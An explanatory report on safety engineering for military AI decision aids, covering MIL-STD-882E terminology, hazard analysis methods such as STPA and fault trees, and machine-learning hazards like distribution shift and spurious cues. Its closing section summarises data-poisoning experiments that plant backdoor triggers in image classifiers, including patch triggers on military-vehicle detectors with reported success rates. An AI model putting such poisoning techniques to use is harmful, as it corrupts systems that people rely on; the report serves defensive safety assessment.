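# Managing safety risks in military autonomous systems and AI decision aids

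## What counts as a hazard, a risk and a military AI system

System safety is the branch of engineering that deals with unintended harm from machines. Its practitioners list the conditions under which a weapon, a vehicle or a program could kill, injure or destroy by accident. They estimate how bad and how likely each outcome would be, and change the design until someone with the authority accepts the remaining risk. The discipline took shape in American missile programmes of the 1950s and 1960s, and armed forces now apply it to most of the equipment they buy. The governing text in the United States is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers usually cite as MIL-STD-882E.

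Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence to this equipment. Much of it is machine learning, meaning software that learns its behaviour from training examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A safety engineer cannot learn much from reading the code about how such software will respond to an input unlike those examples. The established process still applies, but its terms have to be used carefully, because engineers, commanders and computer-security staff use several of them to mean different things.

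### The warship and the swarm

*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes a scenario that contains most of the difficulties. A destroyer patrolling contested waters carries a decision aid, which is software that gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the decision to that person. The aid classifies approaching drones and recommends whether to engage them. Previous swarms were all harmless and were probably there to watch the ship. Now a much smaller swarm approaches, and either recommendation can cause a mishap. If the ship holds fire and the drones are armed, they may hit it. Engaging harmless drones would destroy something that threatened nobody and might provoke a real attack.

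### From cause to loss

Suppose the small swarm is armed. The chain of events begins before the patrol, when developers train the aid on encounters in which no swarm attacked. MIL-STD-882E calls this a causal factor, a mechanism that triggers a hazard. During the patrol, the aid labels the swarm harmless and recommends holding fire. This is a failure mode, a specific way in which a part, program or person can fail to do what is needed. The ship now faces a hazard, a condition that could lead to a mishap, because armed drones are closing in and nobody is preparing to stop them. If the drones strike and kill sailors, that is a mishap, an unintended event that causes death, injury, damage or loss.

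A hazard can exist without leading to a mishap, since a lookout may notice the weapons or the drones may miss. Each step from cause to mishap also needs its own remedy. More varied training data addresses the cause, while a second sensor might catch the wrong label after the aid has produced it.

In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Cruz and colleagues count outdated data on enemy tactics as a failure mode, alongside the decision aid's failure to respond in time. In the chain above, outdated data is a cause, while a late response is a failure. The distinction matters because updating the data will not speed up slow software.

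Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the US Army's aviation safety office, points to hazards in which nothing fails, and to human contributions that come from doctrine, training or culture instead of design. For example, the warship's decision aid might correctly report that a swarm is "probably harmless", but the ship would still be exposed if its doctrine required the crew to stand down in response.

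Risk is the severity of a possible mishap combined with its probability. Because each risk concerns a particular mishap, one hazard can carry several risks. For example, the unopposed swarm might kill sailors, or it might only wreck a radar. Engineers rank risks by placing them in a matrix of severity and probability. Residual risk is what remains after all chosen measures have taken effect. If the Navy fits a second sensor and trains officers to question the aid, the probability of a hit falls but does not reach zero.

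The 2012 standard defines "initial risk" as the first assessment, which serves as a fixed baseline, and "target risk" as the level the programme manager plans to reach, but its list of definitions has no entry for residual risk. The risk that remains may be higher than the target if the measures achieve less than planned. The Department of the Air Force's *Risk Management* (2026), an instruction for commanders and staff, defines residual risk as the result of reassessing a hazard with the effects of the chosen controls included.

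Some events on the warship are hard to classify as mishaps. A crew that fires on harmless drones does so deliberately, but in the standard's definition "unintentional" describes the harm and not the act, so a deliberate shot at a wrongly identified target can qualify. Cruz and colleagues thought that such an attack might pose no safety concern in itself and that the danger lay in the enemy's response. Two years later, the Department of Defense amended the standard. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that Change 1, of September 2023, added a definition of civilian harm that covers the death or injury of civilians and damage to civilian objects from military operations. The standard's concerns now plainly include the destruction of harmless drones that belong to a fishing company, while the case for including drones that belong to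 a foreign navy that is only watching still rests on the loss of property and the risk of retaliation.

The opposite error, missing a swarm, also raises a boundary question. In the traditional division of labour that Mutuel sketches, survivability specialists handle enemy threats and work separately from system safety. A missed swarm concerns both groups, because the flaw is in the ship's own software and the enemy causes the damage.

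A wrong recommendation that hurts nobody is not a mishap, but it might still have to be reported under a draft scheme for the Department of Defense, which a law firm described in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. The draft's "covered AI incident" includes events that could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operation outside approved limits and a material loss of performance.

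### Weapons, vehicles and decision aids

"Military AI" covers systems with little in common. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. They treat decision support, weapons, mission and logistics support, and office work separately. A coarser division into weapons, other vehicles and decision aids is enough for most safety purposes.

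An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Other autonomous vehicles, such as driverless supply trucks and uncrewed survey boats, steer themselves but do not select targets, and their typical mishaps are collisions, groundings and crashes. A decision aid does not move or fire anything, so it can cause harm only through what people do, or fail to do, after reading its output. Wood and colleagues date military decision support systems to the 1970s, when these systems relied on complex decision trees. Current versions range from platforms that merge satellite, radar and social-media data to software that nominates targets.

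These divisions describe roles, and the same software can serve in more than one. The classifier in the warship's decision aid could guide a missile instead, with the same training data and the same errors, but its output would then lead more directly to an explosion. The Army's aviation safety office grades this directness on a three-level scale, with each level split in two. Mutuel gives only the names of the grades, so the warship examples in the table are illustrations added here.

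| Grade | Name | What it could mean on the warship |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | The software clears clutter from the radar picture |
| 1B | Human cognitive assistance in decision-making | The software classifies the swarm and recommends engaging or holding fire |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | The officer assigns the software a task, such as tracking each drone |
| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Officer and software run the defence together and pass tasks back and forth |
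| 3A | Overridable machine decisions and actions | The software opens fire unless the officer stops it |
| 3B | Non-overridable machine decisions and actions | The software opens fire and the officer cannot stop it |

The aid in the running example is at level 1B. A weapon at level 3A meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system because it acts without waiting for the officer, and it counts as supervised because the officer can intervene. Mutuel expects developers to seek the Army's approval for systems from level 1 up to 3A, which covers every grade except the one with no override.

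The scale measures how much authority designers gave the machine, not how closely a tired crew checks a recommendation with seconds to spare. Wood and colleagues similarly observe that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on the context and limits of use than on the system itself.

### The eight elements of MIL-STD-882E

The Department of Defense arranges system safety work in eight elements:

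1. Document the approach to system safety.
2. Identify the hazards and record them.
3. Assess the risk of each hazard.
4. Identify measures that could reduce the risk.
5. Select measures and put them in place.
6. Verify that the measures are present and that they work.
7. Have the proper authority accept the remaining risk.
8. Manage risk for the rest of the system's life.

Teams typically follow this order, but they may go back and repeat steps. They keep a record called the hazard tracking system, which lists every hazard with its possible mishaps, its risk assessments, the measures the team chose, the proof that they work and the name of whoever accepted the risk. The risk must be accepted before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the known hazard, so a sea trial of the warship's aid needs its own acceptance, well before the fleet receives the aid.

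The standard predates most of the AI that engineers now apply it to. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported for the Pentagon's engineering office that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. They also reported that the Air Force would prepare a revision F if the Defense Department's standardization council approved. Mutuel lists AI and machine learning among the subjects for that revision. Revision F had apparently not appeared by 1 May 2026, when the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued a supplement that still cites revision E.

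### The engineer's process and the commander's

A commander who sends the destroyer on patrol uses a different process. The Department of the Air Force's version has five steps: identify hazards, assess them, develop controls and decide, implement the controls, and supervise and evaluate. All five would be familiar to an engineer, but the two processes examine different things for different purposes.

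System safety covers the design of a system, on behalf of everyone who will use it, while operational risk management covers an activity. The programme manager, the official in charge of developing and buying the system, runs the system safety effort with the contractor, within limits of cost, schedule and performance. The Air Force applies operational risk management to troop movements and air shows, and even to its members' camping trips and home repairs. The person in charge of the activity considers whether its benefit outweighs the danger, and may cancel it.

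The commander also uses "hazard" more broadly than the engineer does. The Air Force instruction counts anything that can cause mission failure, and its examples include budget overruns, diplomatic tension and bad publicity. Under that definition, an aid that advises holding fire so often that the destroyer cannot protect a convoy is a hazard even if nobody is hurt. An engineer using MIL-STD-882E would treat the same behaviour as a performance problem unless it could lead to death, injury, damage or loss.

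Institutions handle the two separately. The Air Force's acquisition officials lead on risk in development and testing, its Chief of Safety leads on risk in missions and personal activities, and the instruction leaves detailed acquisition procedures to other publications. MIL-STD-882E calls for engineers to deal with hazards during design, "rather than addressing hazards as operational considerations". This division is workable for a conventional shell, because engineers can establish the temperatures at which the fuse functions and the commander can decide where to shoot.

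AI weakens the arrangement because an aid's error rate depends on where people use it. To estimate how often the warship's aid will misjudge a swarm, engineers need to know which waters the ship will patrol and what kinds of drone fly there. The commander needs to know what was in the training data to judge how dangerous the patrol is. If the aid also keeps learning from encounters at sea, as in the scenario of Cruz and colleagues, each patrol changes the product that the engineers assessed.

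Mutuel calls the result "composite" risk, in which risk from the equipment and risk from the operation merge. She wants the units that receive an AI system to monitor it and report back to those who manage its risk, and she wants hazard analysis to start from how soldiers intend to use the system. It also becomes hard to define the boundaries of what is being analyzed. She shows a picture of a controller for ground robots, surrounded by operators, friendly forces, noncombatants and threats, and asks where the "system under analysis" is.

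Her briefing is a plan from one office, and it overstates how separate the two kinds of risk were before AI. MIL-STD-882E already requires engineers to consider intended use, the operational environment and the people at the controls, and its eighth element covers later changes of users and missions. AI enlarges this overlap and speeds up the changes in risk. A change of mission that once called for an occasional review can now invalidate the evidence behind an aid's risk assessment overnight.

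### Which "risk management framework"?

The phrase "risk management framework" is also ambiguous. In American defence circles it usually refers to Special Publication 800-37 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which concerns the security and privacy of information systems. Staff categorise a system and the information in it, then select, implement and assess protective controls. A senior official then authorises the system, and monitoring continues. A Department of the Air Force instruction uses the phrase in this sense when it refers computer systems to a separate process, but later uses it as the heading for the general approach that commanders follow.

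NIST also has an AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. It is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it covers harms as different as unfair lending decisions and unsafe machinery. Neither NIST document is a weapon safety standard, and neither has an equivalent of the rule that a named authority must accept the risk of a mishap before a crew goes near the weapon.

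Some safety assessments borrow security methods. Cruz and colleagues used SP 800-37 to rate the safety risks of battle management aids, arguing that every military branch already evaluates its information systems that way. Reflecting the framework's origins in security, their list of hazards common to AI systems includes natural disasters, power loss and network attacks, which threaten any computer installation. Some of this applies to safety, because an intruder who corrupts training data can cause a mishap, just as a careless developer can. But security authorisation does not establish that an aid can tell an armed swarm from a harmless one, so the warship's aid could pass every security check and still recommend holding fire against an armed swarm.

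## How hazards are found

MIL-STD-882E requires a team to identify and record hazards, but it leaves the choice of technique largely open. The main techniques differ in where the search begins. A team can start from past accidents, what the system has to do, the system's parts, a mishap the team fears, or the commands that people and machines give one another. The starting point affects which hazards the team is likely to notice.

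### Preliminary hazard lists

Engineers usually begin with a preliminary hazard list, which they draw up before a detailed design exists. They compare the new concept with accident reports, old hazard records and lessons from similar systems, and write down whatever might go wrong. The list contains little analysis, but it is inexpensive to produce and gives later work a starting point.

A list of common hazards depends on its writers' experience. Cruz and colleagues drew on years of assessing military computer systems, which helps to explain why their ten common hazards include so little specific to machine learning. Engineers have few accident reports about learning systems at sea, so a list built from past accidents will include few of those systems' hazards.

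### Breaking an engagement into functions

Analysts can also start from what the system has to do. They divide the mission into functions and subfunctions, then ask what would happen if each one were done wrongly, late or not at all. Cruz and colleagues did this for a generic air and missile defence engagement, using modelling software to map how four functions feed into one another.

| Function | What happens | Safety concerns | One example |
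|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Sensors and the aid detect, track and identify a threat | 9 | The system takes a friendly craft for a threat |
| Communicate | The aid and the crew settle on a course of action | 7 | The aid's recommendation arrives late |
| Engage | The crew or the aid selects a weapon, sends the launch command and launches | 7 | The wrong interceptor launches |
| Kill assessment | The aid judges whether the interceptor destroyed the threat | 7 | The aid counts a miss as a kill |

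Each of the 30 concerns is listed with the functions and equipment involved and one or more of four causes: a fault in operation, an error in the AI's programming, an enemy attack, or a problem between people and the machine. Errors in the AI's programming appear in 22 of the 30. They are involved in only two of the seven concerns under "engage" but in all seven under "kill assessment", because there the aid combines the sensor reports and decides whether the target is gone. A team that considered only the moment of firing would overlook these later errors. If the aid wrongly reports a kill, the crew may stop shooting at a drone that is still flying.

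The breakdown also has gaps. None of the nine sensing concerns plainly describes the running example's central error, in which the aid mistakes an armed swarm for a harmless one. The nearest entries cover confusing one type of weapon with another and mistaking a friend for a threat. Cruz and colleagues discuss the armed swarm only in their commentary and in a later summary of problems.

Effects that build up across functions are also easy to miss. If sensing, deciding and launching each take the longest time their specifications allow, the ship may fire too late even though no function has exceeded its limit. The analysis includes one problem of this kind, a kill assessment that finishes too late for the ship to fire again. But the diagram of that function leaves out the loop that sends a missed target back to the start of the engagement.

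### Failure modes and fault trees

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a system's components. The team lists the ways each component could fail and traces each failure to its effect on the whole system. For instance, if a radar receiver on the destroyer lost sensitivity, the aid would detect drones later and the officer would have less time to decide. The output is a long table with a row for every failure mode, which helps designers see which parts they could strengthen or duplicate.

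A fault tree works backward from a mishap. The team puts the mishap at the top and asks what could cause it, then asks the same of each answer until it reaches causes it can act on. Cruz and colleagues drew two trees for the defence of a ship, one for a successful attack by armed drones and one for the ship attacking harmless drones. They identified nine failure modes, including the loss of training data and its leakage to the enemy.

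Causes in a fault tree meet at "gates". At an OR gate any one cause is enough, while an AND gate needs all of them together. If the causes are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of their probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the aid mislabels one armed swarm in 100 and the officer overlooks such an error one time in ten. Multiplying these rates in the tree gives one unopposed attack per 1,000 armed swarms. But the officer sees the swarm mainly through the aid's display. If the officer accepts nine wrong labels out of ten, the rate is nine per 1,000, which is nine times the tree's estimate.

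In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) make independence central to their criticism of both methods. They argue that breaking a system into parts works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and do not affect one another through feedback loops. Calculating a probability also requires failures to be random, and software and human errors are not random. In one of their examples, which concerns aircraft batteries, the manufacturer had estimated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Fans and valves should have removed the smoke, but the malfunction also cut power to the system that controlled the valves.

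Some accidents happen without any part failing. In one case, a Navy pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. The software had a feature, apparently unknown to everyone involved, that chose a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile. The pilot had followed instructions, and the software had worked as its designers intended. Even a flawless failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the missile, launcher and computer could have missed the danger.

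The criticism can go too far, because a skilled analyst can add "the officer trusts a wrong label" to a fault tree. Cruz and colleagues included wrong recommendations and poor training in theirs. But the method does not lead analysts to look for such entries, so it depends on someone having already thought of them.

### STPA, step by step

Leveson and Thomas offer System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as the alternative. Analysts using it look for hazards in how people and machines control one another, whether or not anything has failed. The method has four steps.

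To **define the purpose**, the team agrees on the losses it wants to prevent. A loss is anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable, including a failed mission or a leaked secret, so the term is broader than "mishap". The team then names the hazards that could lead to those losses. Each hazard must be a state of the whole system that its designers or operators can influence, so "the classifier fails" is a cause rather than a hazard. Leveson and Thomas recommend grouping hazards once there are more than seven to ten. They also warn against using "unsafe" in the description of a hazard, since the description should define what unsafe means.

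The team models the control structure by drawing a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. On the destroyer, the officer gives orders to the weapons crew, and the crew operates the launchers. The radar sends data to the aid, which sends labels and recommendations to the officer. The recommendations count as feedback because the aid has no authority over the officer. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on an internal picture of the situation, called a process model, and can give a dangerous command when that picture is wrong.

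**Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, the team asks how it could lead to a hazard. There are four ways:

1. Somebody withholds the command when the situation requires it.
2. Somebody gives the command when it is dangerous.
3. Somebody gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. Somebody stops it too soon or keeps it in force too long, which applies only to commands that have a duration.

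A full entry states who gives the command, which of the four ways applies, what the command is, the context, and the resulting hazard. The context has to describe the real situation, as in "The officer withholds fire while an armed swarm approaches." Adding "because the officer believes the swarm is harmless" would mix in a cause, which belongs to the next step. STPA is a worst-case method, so the team also disregards safeguards at this stage and keeps the entry even though a lookout might notice the weapons.

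To identify loss scenarios, the team asks why a controller might give an unsafe command and why a safe command might not take effect. For example, the officer could order the crew to engage in time, but the order might never reach the launcher.

The table applies these steps to one command, the officer's order to engage, which stays in force until the officer cancels it. The entries are examples, and a real analysis would find many causes for each unsafe control action.

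| Item | Description | One cause | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Sailors die or suffer injury | | |
| Hazard | Armed drones come within striking range while the ship does nothing effective to stop them | | The ship must begin an effective defence before armed drones come within striking range |
| Order withheld | The officer does not order the crew to engage while an armed swarm approaches | The aid labels the swarm harmless because no swarm in its training data attacked | The aid must label a swarm "unknown" if it differs from the training encounters by more than a set amount |
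| Order given | The officer orders the crew to engage decoys while an armed swarm approaches from another direction | The aid ranks groups by distance alone, and the decoys are closer | The aid must show every unidentified group and the weapons that would remain after each engagement |
| Order mistimed | The officer orders the crew to engage after the armed swarm has come too close to stop | The aid waits for more radar data before it recommends anything | The aid must show the time left and give its best assessment before a set deadline |
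| Order stopped too soon | The officer cancels the engagement while armed drones are still flying | The aid counts a miss as a kill | The aid must keep a drone on the display until a second sensor confirms its destruction |

These requirements all favour firing, because the only hazard in the table is an unopposed attack. A second hazard, in which the ship fires on drones that threaten nobody, would favour holding fire. The deadline for a "best assessment" could then count as a cause of harm, because it forces the aid to judge a fishing company's drones on too little data. A team using STPA can find this conflict while the software is still easy to change, but somebody with authority still has to decide how long the ship should wait.

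### What the Army's aviation safety office found

The US Army's aviation safety office chose STPA for AI largely to bring together specialists in hardware, software, cybersecurity, human factors and survivability, who traditionally work apart. Mutuel argues that a team can use the method to examine these specialists' concerns together. The team can start while planners are still deciding how to use the system, and can repeat the analysis as the software changes. The office fits STPA into the eight elements of MIL-STD-882E and uses the resulting loss scenarios to write requirements and test cases.

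The office tried the method on "future vertical lift", the Army's effort to develop new helicopters and the drones that would fly with them. Analysts identified stakeholders from operational plans, doctrine and the law of armed conflict, then asked what each group stood to lose. The groups included commanders, aircrew, maintenance staff, ground scouts, flight instructors and noncombatants. The analysts left out the enemy, whom they treat as a source of danger rather than a group whose losses they want to prevent.

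According to Mutuel, the work revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases that spanned disciplines. An interface is missing when two people or systems need to exchange something but the design gives them no way to do it. An FMEA would tend to miss this kind of gap, because a connection that nobody designed is not on the parts list. Mutuel's briefing includes no count of these discoveries and no comparison with the findings of the Army's existing analyses. The Army cancelled one of the aircraft, the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, in February 2024, so there will be no service record to show how many of its hazards the analysts missed.

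Mutuel also warns that system-theoretic methods offer "an avenue but not a complete solution". Existing hazard analyses may be poorly suited to AI systems with very flexible and uncertain uses. The results also depend heavily on the team, so two teams could find different hazards in the same aid. A team needs an experienced facilitator, people from operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and members who are willing to question their own assumptions.

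### Applying the methods to machine learning

Outside the Army's programmes, *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three civilian systems that use machine learning: a program that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin doser, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The sepsis program most resembles the warship's aid, because it raises a warning and a clinician decides what to do. The researchers could use all four steps of STPA, but had to adapt them to models whose workings are hard to inspect, to systems that act without a person, and to outputs as varied as pictures. These changes differed between kinds of model, so a team that has learned to analyse a simple predictor cannot assume that the same analysis will work for a generative model. The paper documents the researchers' own experience of STPA and does not compare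 it with another method.

STPA can lead a team to the question of why the aid mislabelled a swarm, but the answer may lie in thousands of training examples. Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, describe four analyses aimed at the trained component itself:

- A system analysis traces how the component's output affects safety-critical functions.
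- An operating domain analysis compares the conditions of use with those covered in training, and checks that limits keep the system inside them.
- A data analysis examines where the training and test data came from, how good they are and whether there are enough of them.
- A model analysis examines whether the model is too simple or too complex for its task and how it responds to hazardous inputs.

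For the warship, the data analysis should show that no swarm in the training set attacked. An operating domain analysis might show that the new patrol area contains drone types the aid has never encountered. Devoid and Middendorf argue that ordinary software safety work will miss such problems, partly because software engineers may not know how to judge training data. They work for A-P-T Research, the contractor that developed this process, and they present no trial of it. Their explanation also relies heavily on AI giving different outputs for the same input, although many trained classifiers give the same output every time. The four analyses are still useful for such classifiers, because unfamiliar inputs can mislead them too.

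### CNA's checklist

A checklist is less demanding than any of these methods. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, built a very large one at CNA, the US Navy's federally funded research centre. They collected concerns from almost 200 documents, including military targeting doctrine, papers on self-driving cars and facial recognition, and publications by groups that want to ban autonomous weapons. This produced 4,641 entries. The team removed duplicates, along with anything that autonomy did not cause, that raised no legal or ethical issue, or that nobody could measure, test or act on. It sorted the remaining 565 "risk elements" into 13 dimensions:

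1. Standard semantics and concepts
2. Continuity of legal accountability
3. Degree of autonomy
4. Necessity of autonomy
5. Command and control
6. Presence of persons and objects protected from the use of force
7. Pre-operational audit logs
8. Operational audit logs
9. Human-machine teaming
10. Test and evaluation adequacy
11. Autonomy training and education
12. Mission duration and geographic extent
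13. Civil and natural rights

Each element is a question, such as whether the system can alert its operator to a malfunction. The questions in CNA (2021) are meant for procurement staff, who can turn them into contract requirements, and for commanders, who can work through them before an operation. For example, if enemy jamming might cut the link to the operator, the commander cannot safely answer "yes" to the question about malfunctions and has to reduce the risk or accept it.

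The questions are not ranked, because their importance changes with the mission. Frequent mention was not taken as a sign of importance either. For example, a system's ability to recognise surrender clearly matters in many operations, but it appeared in only two of the documents.

The checklist is a useful memory aid, especially for legal and ethical concerns that an engineer working from a parts list would not come across. But its filters exclude some safety problems. For example, a steering fault that could wreck an autonomous boat but harm nobody might not qualify, because it might raise no legal or ethical issue. Decision aids also fit poorly into the checklist's categories. Stumborg and colleagues place aids that use no force under civil and natural rights rather than the dimension on protected persons, but an aid that recommends firing seems out of place there, and a user who relied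 on the headings could miss relevant questions. The checklist also cannot show how two acceptable answers might combine into a hazard.

### Which method finds more, and when to stop

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, analysts using STPA found all the causes that the others found and many more, at much lower cost. In some cases the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA identified its cause. This is a good test because it measures the method against a real event. But Leveson and Thomas developed STPA themselves, and their handbook gives no numbers for these comparisons, only references to presentations at STPA workshops.

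A longer list of causes is not necessarily better, since some entries may be trivial or duplicates. A fair trial would give equally skilled teams the same system and the same amount of time, then have independent judges count the important hazards each team found and missed. Neither Mutuel nor Cruz and colleagues report such a trial for military AI, so the case for STPA rests more on good reasoning than on measured results. The argument supports using STPA alongside the older methods, since FMEA remains a sensible way to find out what happens when a radar receiver wears out.

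No method can show that a team has found every hazard. Leveson and Thomas call STPA's four categories of unsafe control action "provably complete", which is plausible because a command is either given or withheld and, if given, has a timing and perhaps a duration. Analysts must still work out the contexts in which each command would be unsafe, and no rule generates every context that matters. The armed swarm, for example, could approach in fog, behind a ferry or during a software update. STPA does offer a partial check, since a hazard may be missing from the list if an unsafe control action leads to none of those already on it.

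Listing every cause is harder still. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for the loss scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to let reviewers look for gaps. Thomas co-wrote the handbook, so the proposal suggests that the original fourth step left much to the analyst.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, say that a team has to argue that its analysis is complete. The team claims that the analysis covers all relevant scenarios and supports the claim with evidence about its process and the competence of its members. It then looks for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the claim, such as an untreated hazard or personal bias. Reviewers can also build a counter-case to try to show that the claim is wrong. The team can stop when it judges that no significant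 doubt remains.

This is still a judgement, but other people can inspect it. On the destroyer, a reviewer might object that nobody on the team has seen the aid work near a fishing fleet. The team could test it there, bring in someone who knows those waters, or restrict the aid to the open sea. If it does none of these, it should record the doubt in the hazard tracking system, where the official who accepts the risk can see it.

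## Technical hazards shared by most AI systems

Some hazards come from AI technology itself and are present in most of its uses, whether the software classifies drones, steers a supply truck or drafts reports. A team can take these hazards from an existing list, but it still has to assess how serious each one is in its own setting.

### The ten common hazards

Cruz and colleagues compiled such a list for battle management aids. It has ten entries, each with an effect on the AI.

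| | Hazard | Effect on the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural disaster | The aid has less information and fewer weapons to recommend |
| 2 | Power loss | The aid goes offline and the crew works manually |
| 3 | Attack through the network | Communications suffer and the aid becomes untrustworthy |
| 4 | Component failure | The aid may recommend equipment that no longer works, unless it receives word of the failure |
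| 5 | Corrupt or incorrect data | The aid becomes untrustworthy |
| 6 | User error or lack of training | The aid's contribution becomes more valuable |
| 7 | Out-of-date system | Recommendations become less useful |
| 8 | Insider threat | Somebody with legitimate access may compromise any part of the system |
| 9 | Weak access controls | Intruders can corrupt or attack the aid more easily |
| 10 | Encryption failure | The enemy may learn the planned response or attack the aid |

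Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that none of these hazards depends on AI. The effect in the sixth entry is doubtful because an untrained officer may need the aid more but is less likely to notice when it is wrong.

Of the entries in the table, corrupt data changes most when the software is a learned model. If a clerk enters a wrong radar frequency in an ordinary database, the decision aid gives wrong answers until somebody corrects the record. If the same error is in the training data, it alters the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers. Correcting the record then has no effect until developers retrain the model. Learned models also fail in ways the table does not list.

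### Inputs unlike the training data

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its answers fit the examples. The model also answers inputs far from any example, even though training did not establish what those answers should be. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, call the resulting loss of performance "brittleness" and note that it can follow a change in the input that a person might consider irrelevant. Developers can make the problem worse while trying to fix it. If they keep adjusting a weapon until it passes trials in Europe, it may perform worse in the tropics than it did before, even if its original training data included tropical scenes.

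Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, used a drone simulator to measure how weather affects object detection. They trained one detector on 1,000 clear aerial images of a simulated city, and five others on images dominated by rain, snow, fog, dust or falling leaves. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found and is 1 for a perfect detector. The clear-weather detector scored 0.68 on new clear images, but 0.31, 0.15 and 0.41 on three sets that mixed several kinds of bad weather. The detectors trained in bad weather did better, scoring 0.48 to 0.57 on two of the mixed sets but only about 0.32 on the hardest. The training sets were small and the scenes were simulated, so these figures are a poor guide to how much performance a fielded sensor would lose.

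Real radar images show a similar decline when only the viewing angle changes. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested the recognition of 40 types of civilian vehicle in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which are pictures of the ground built from radar echoes. Networks trained on images from one downward angle scored 83–89% at that angle, but averaged 58% at angles 15 degrees away and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

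Engineers call a difference between training and use a distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) sets out several kinds, which are easiest to distinguish with *x* for the input and *y* for the correct label:

- In a covariate shift, the inputs *p(x)* change. The destroyer sails into fog, for example.
- In a label shift, the mix of labels *p(y)* changes, while the inputs that go with each label, *p(x|y)*, stay the same. Armed swarms become more common but look as they always did.
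- In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but their correct labels, *p(y|x)*, change. Small swarms that used to watch the ship now attack it.

The third kind is the hardest for the warship to detect. A requirement to label a swarm "unknown" when it differs from the training encounters would catch many drones seen through fog, but not a familiar-looking swarm with new orders.

### Learning the wrong cue

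A model uses whatever features distinguish the labels in its training data, including features unrelated to the target. If every armed drone in the Navy's training data flew over desert, the decision aid might learn to recognise desert instead of armed drones.

Shaya tested for this with a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, on which modern networks score about 99%. He blanked out the centre of every image, which removed the vehicle and left a narrow frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing, so the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle in most cases. This result does not show whether a network trained on whole images relies on the background, but an earlier experiment that Shaya cites suggests that it does. When Belloni and colleagues removed the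 background from the images given to a trained classifier, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%.

A classifier that relies on the background can fail when the scenery changes. On the civilian vehicles, Shaya's network scored 96.8% on images from the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% on new scenes. A network that was given only the vehicles scored 30.8% on the new scenes, so the background had caused some of the first network's errors. But removing it recovered just 8 of the 74 points lost. Most of the drop must have other causes, and a developer who fixed the background problem would still have a classifier that failed on most vehicles in a new place.

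### Wrong labels and poisoned data

People make mistakes when they label training data. In *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), researchers deliberately mislabelled radar images of ten military vehicles. Under standard training, accuracy was 86.4% with a fifth of the labels wrong at random and 77.9% with two fifths wrong. ELR, a training method designed to tolerate bad labels, raised these figures to 98.1% and 96.4%.

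Random errors are easier to handle, but analysts are more likely to confuse things that look alike, such as the T-62 and T-72 tanks. When the researchers mislabelled two fifths of the images as similar vehicles, ELR scored 76.0%, slightly below standard training, while the best rival method they compared scored 88.0%. For the warship, random labelling errors may therefore do less lasting damage than consistently mistaking one drone for another.

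In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants bad examples in the training data. The aim is often to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. The threat to military software is plausible because developers often start from public datasets and models trained by others.

Experiments disagree about how hard it is to plant a backdoor by poisoning training data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing worked 97–100% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 points, which an ordinary test could easily miss. In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues had much less success against detectors of military trucks, tanks and civilian cars. They added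 a small coloured patch to some training images and changed the labels to "military truck". The patch produced the false label at most 10% of the time when a fifth of the images were poisoned, and 52% of the time when two fifths were. But at two fifths, the F1 score on clean images had fallen from 94.2 to 71.5 out of 100, which testers would probably notice. The detectors also mistook many clean images for trucks, so some of the apparent success may have come from the wrong labels rather than the patch. The dataset held only 1,456 images, and a larger military collection might be easier or harder to poison.

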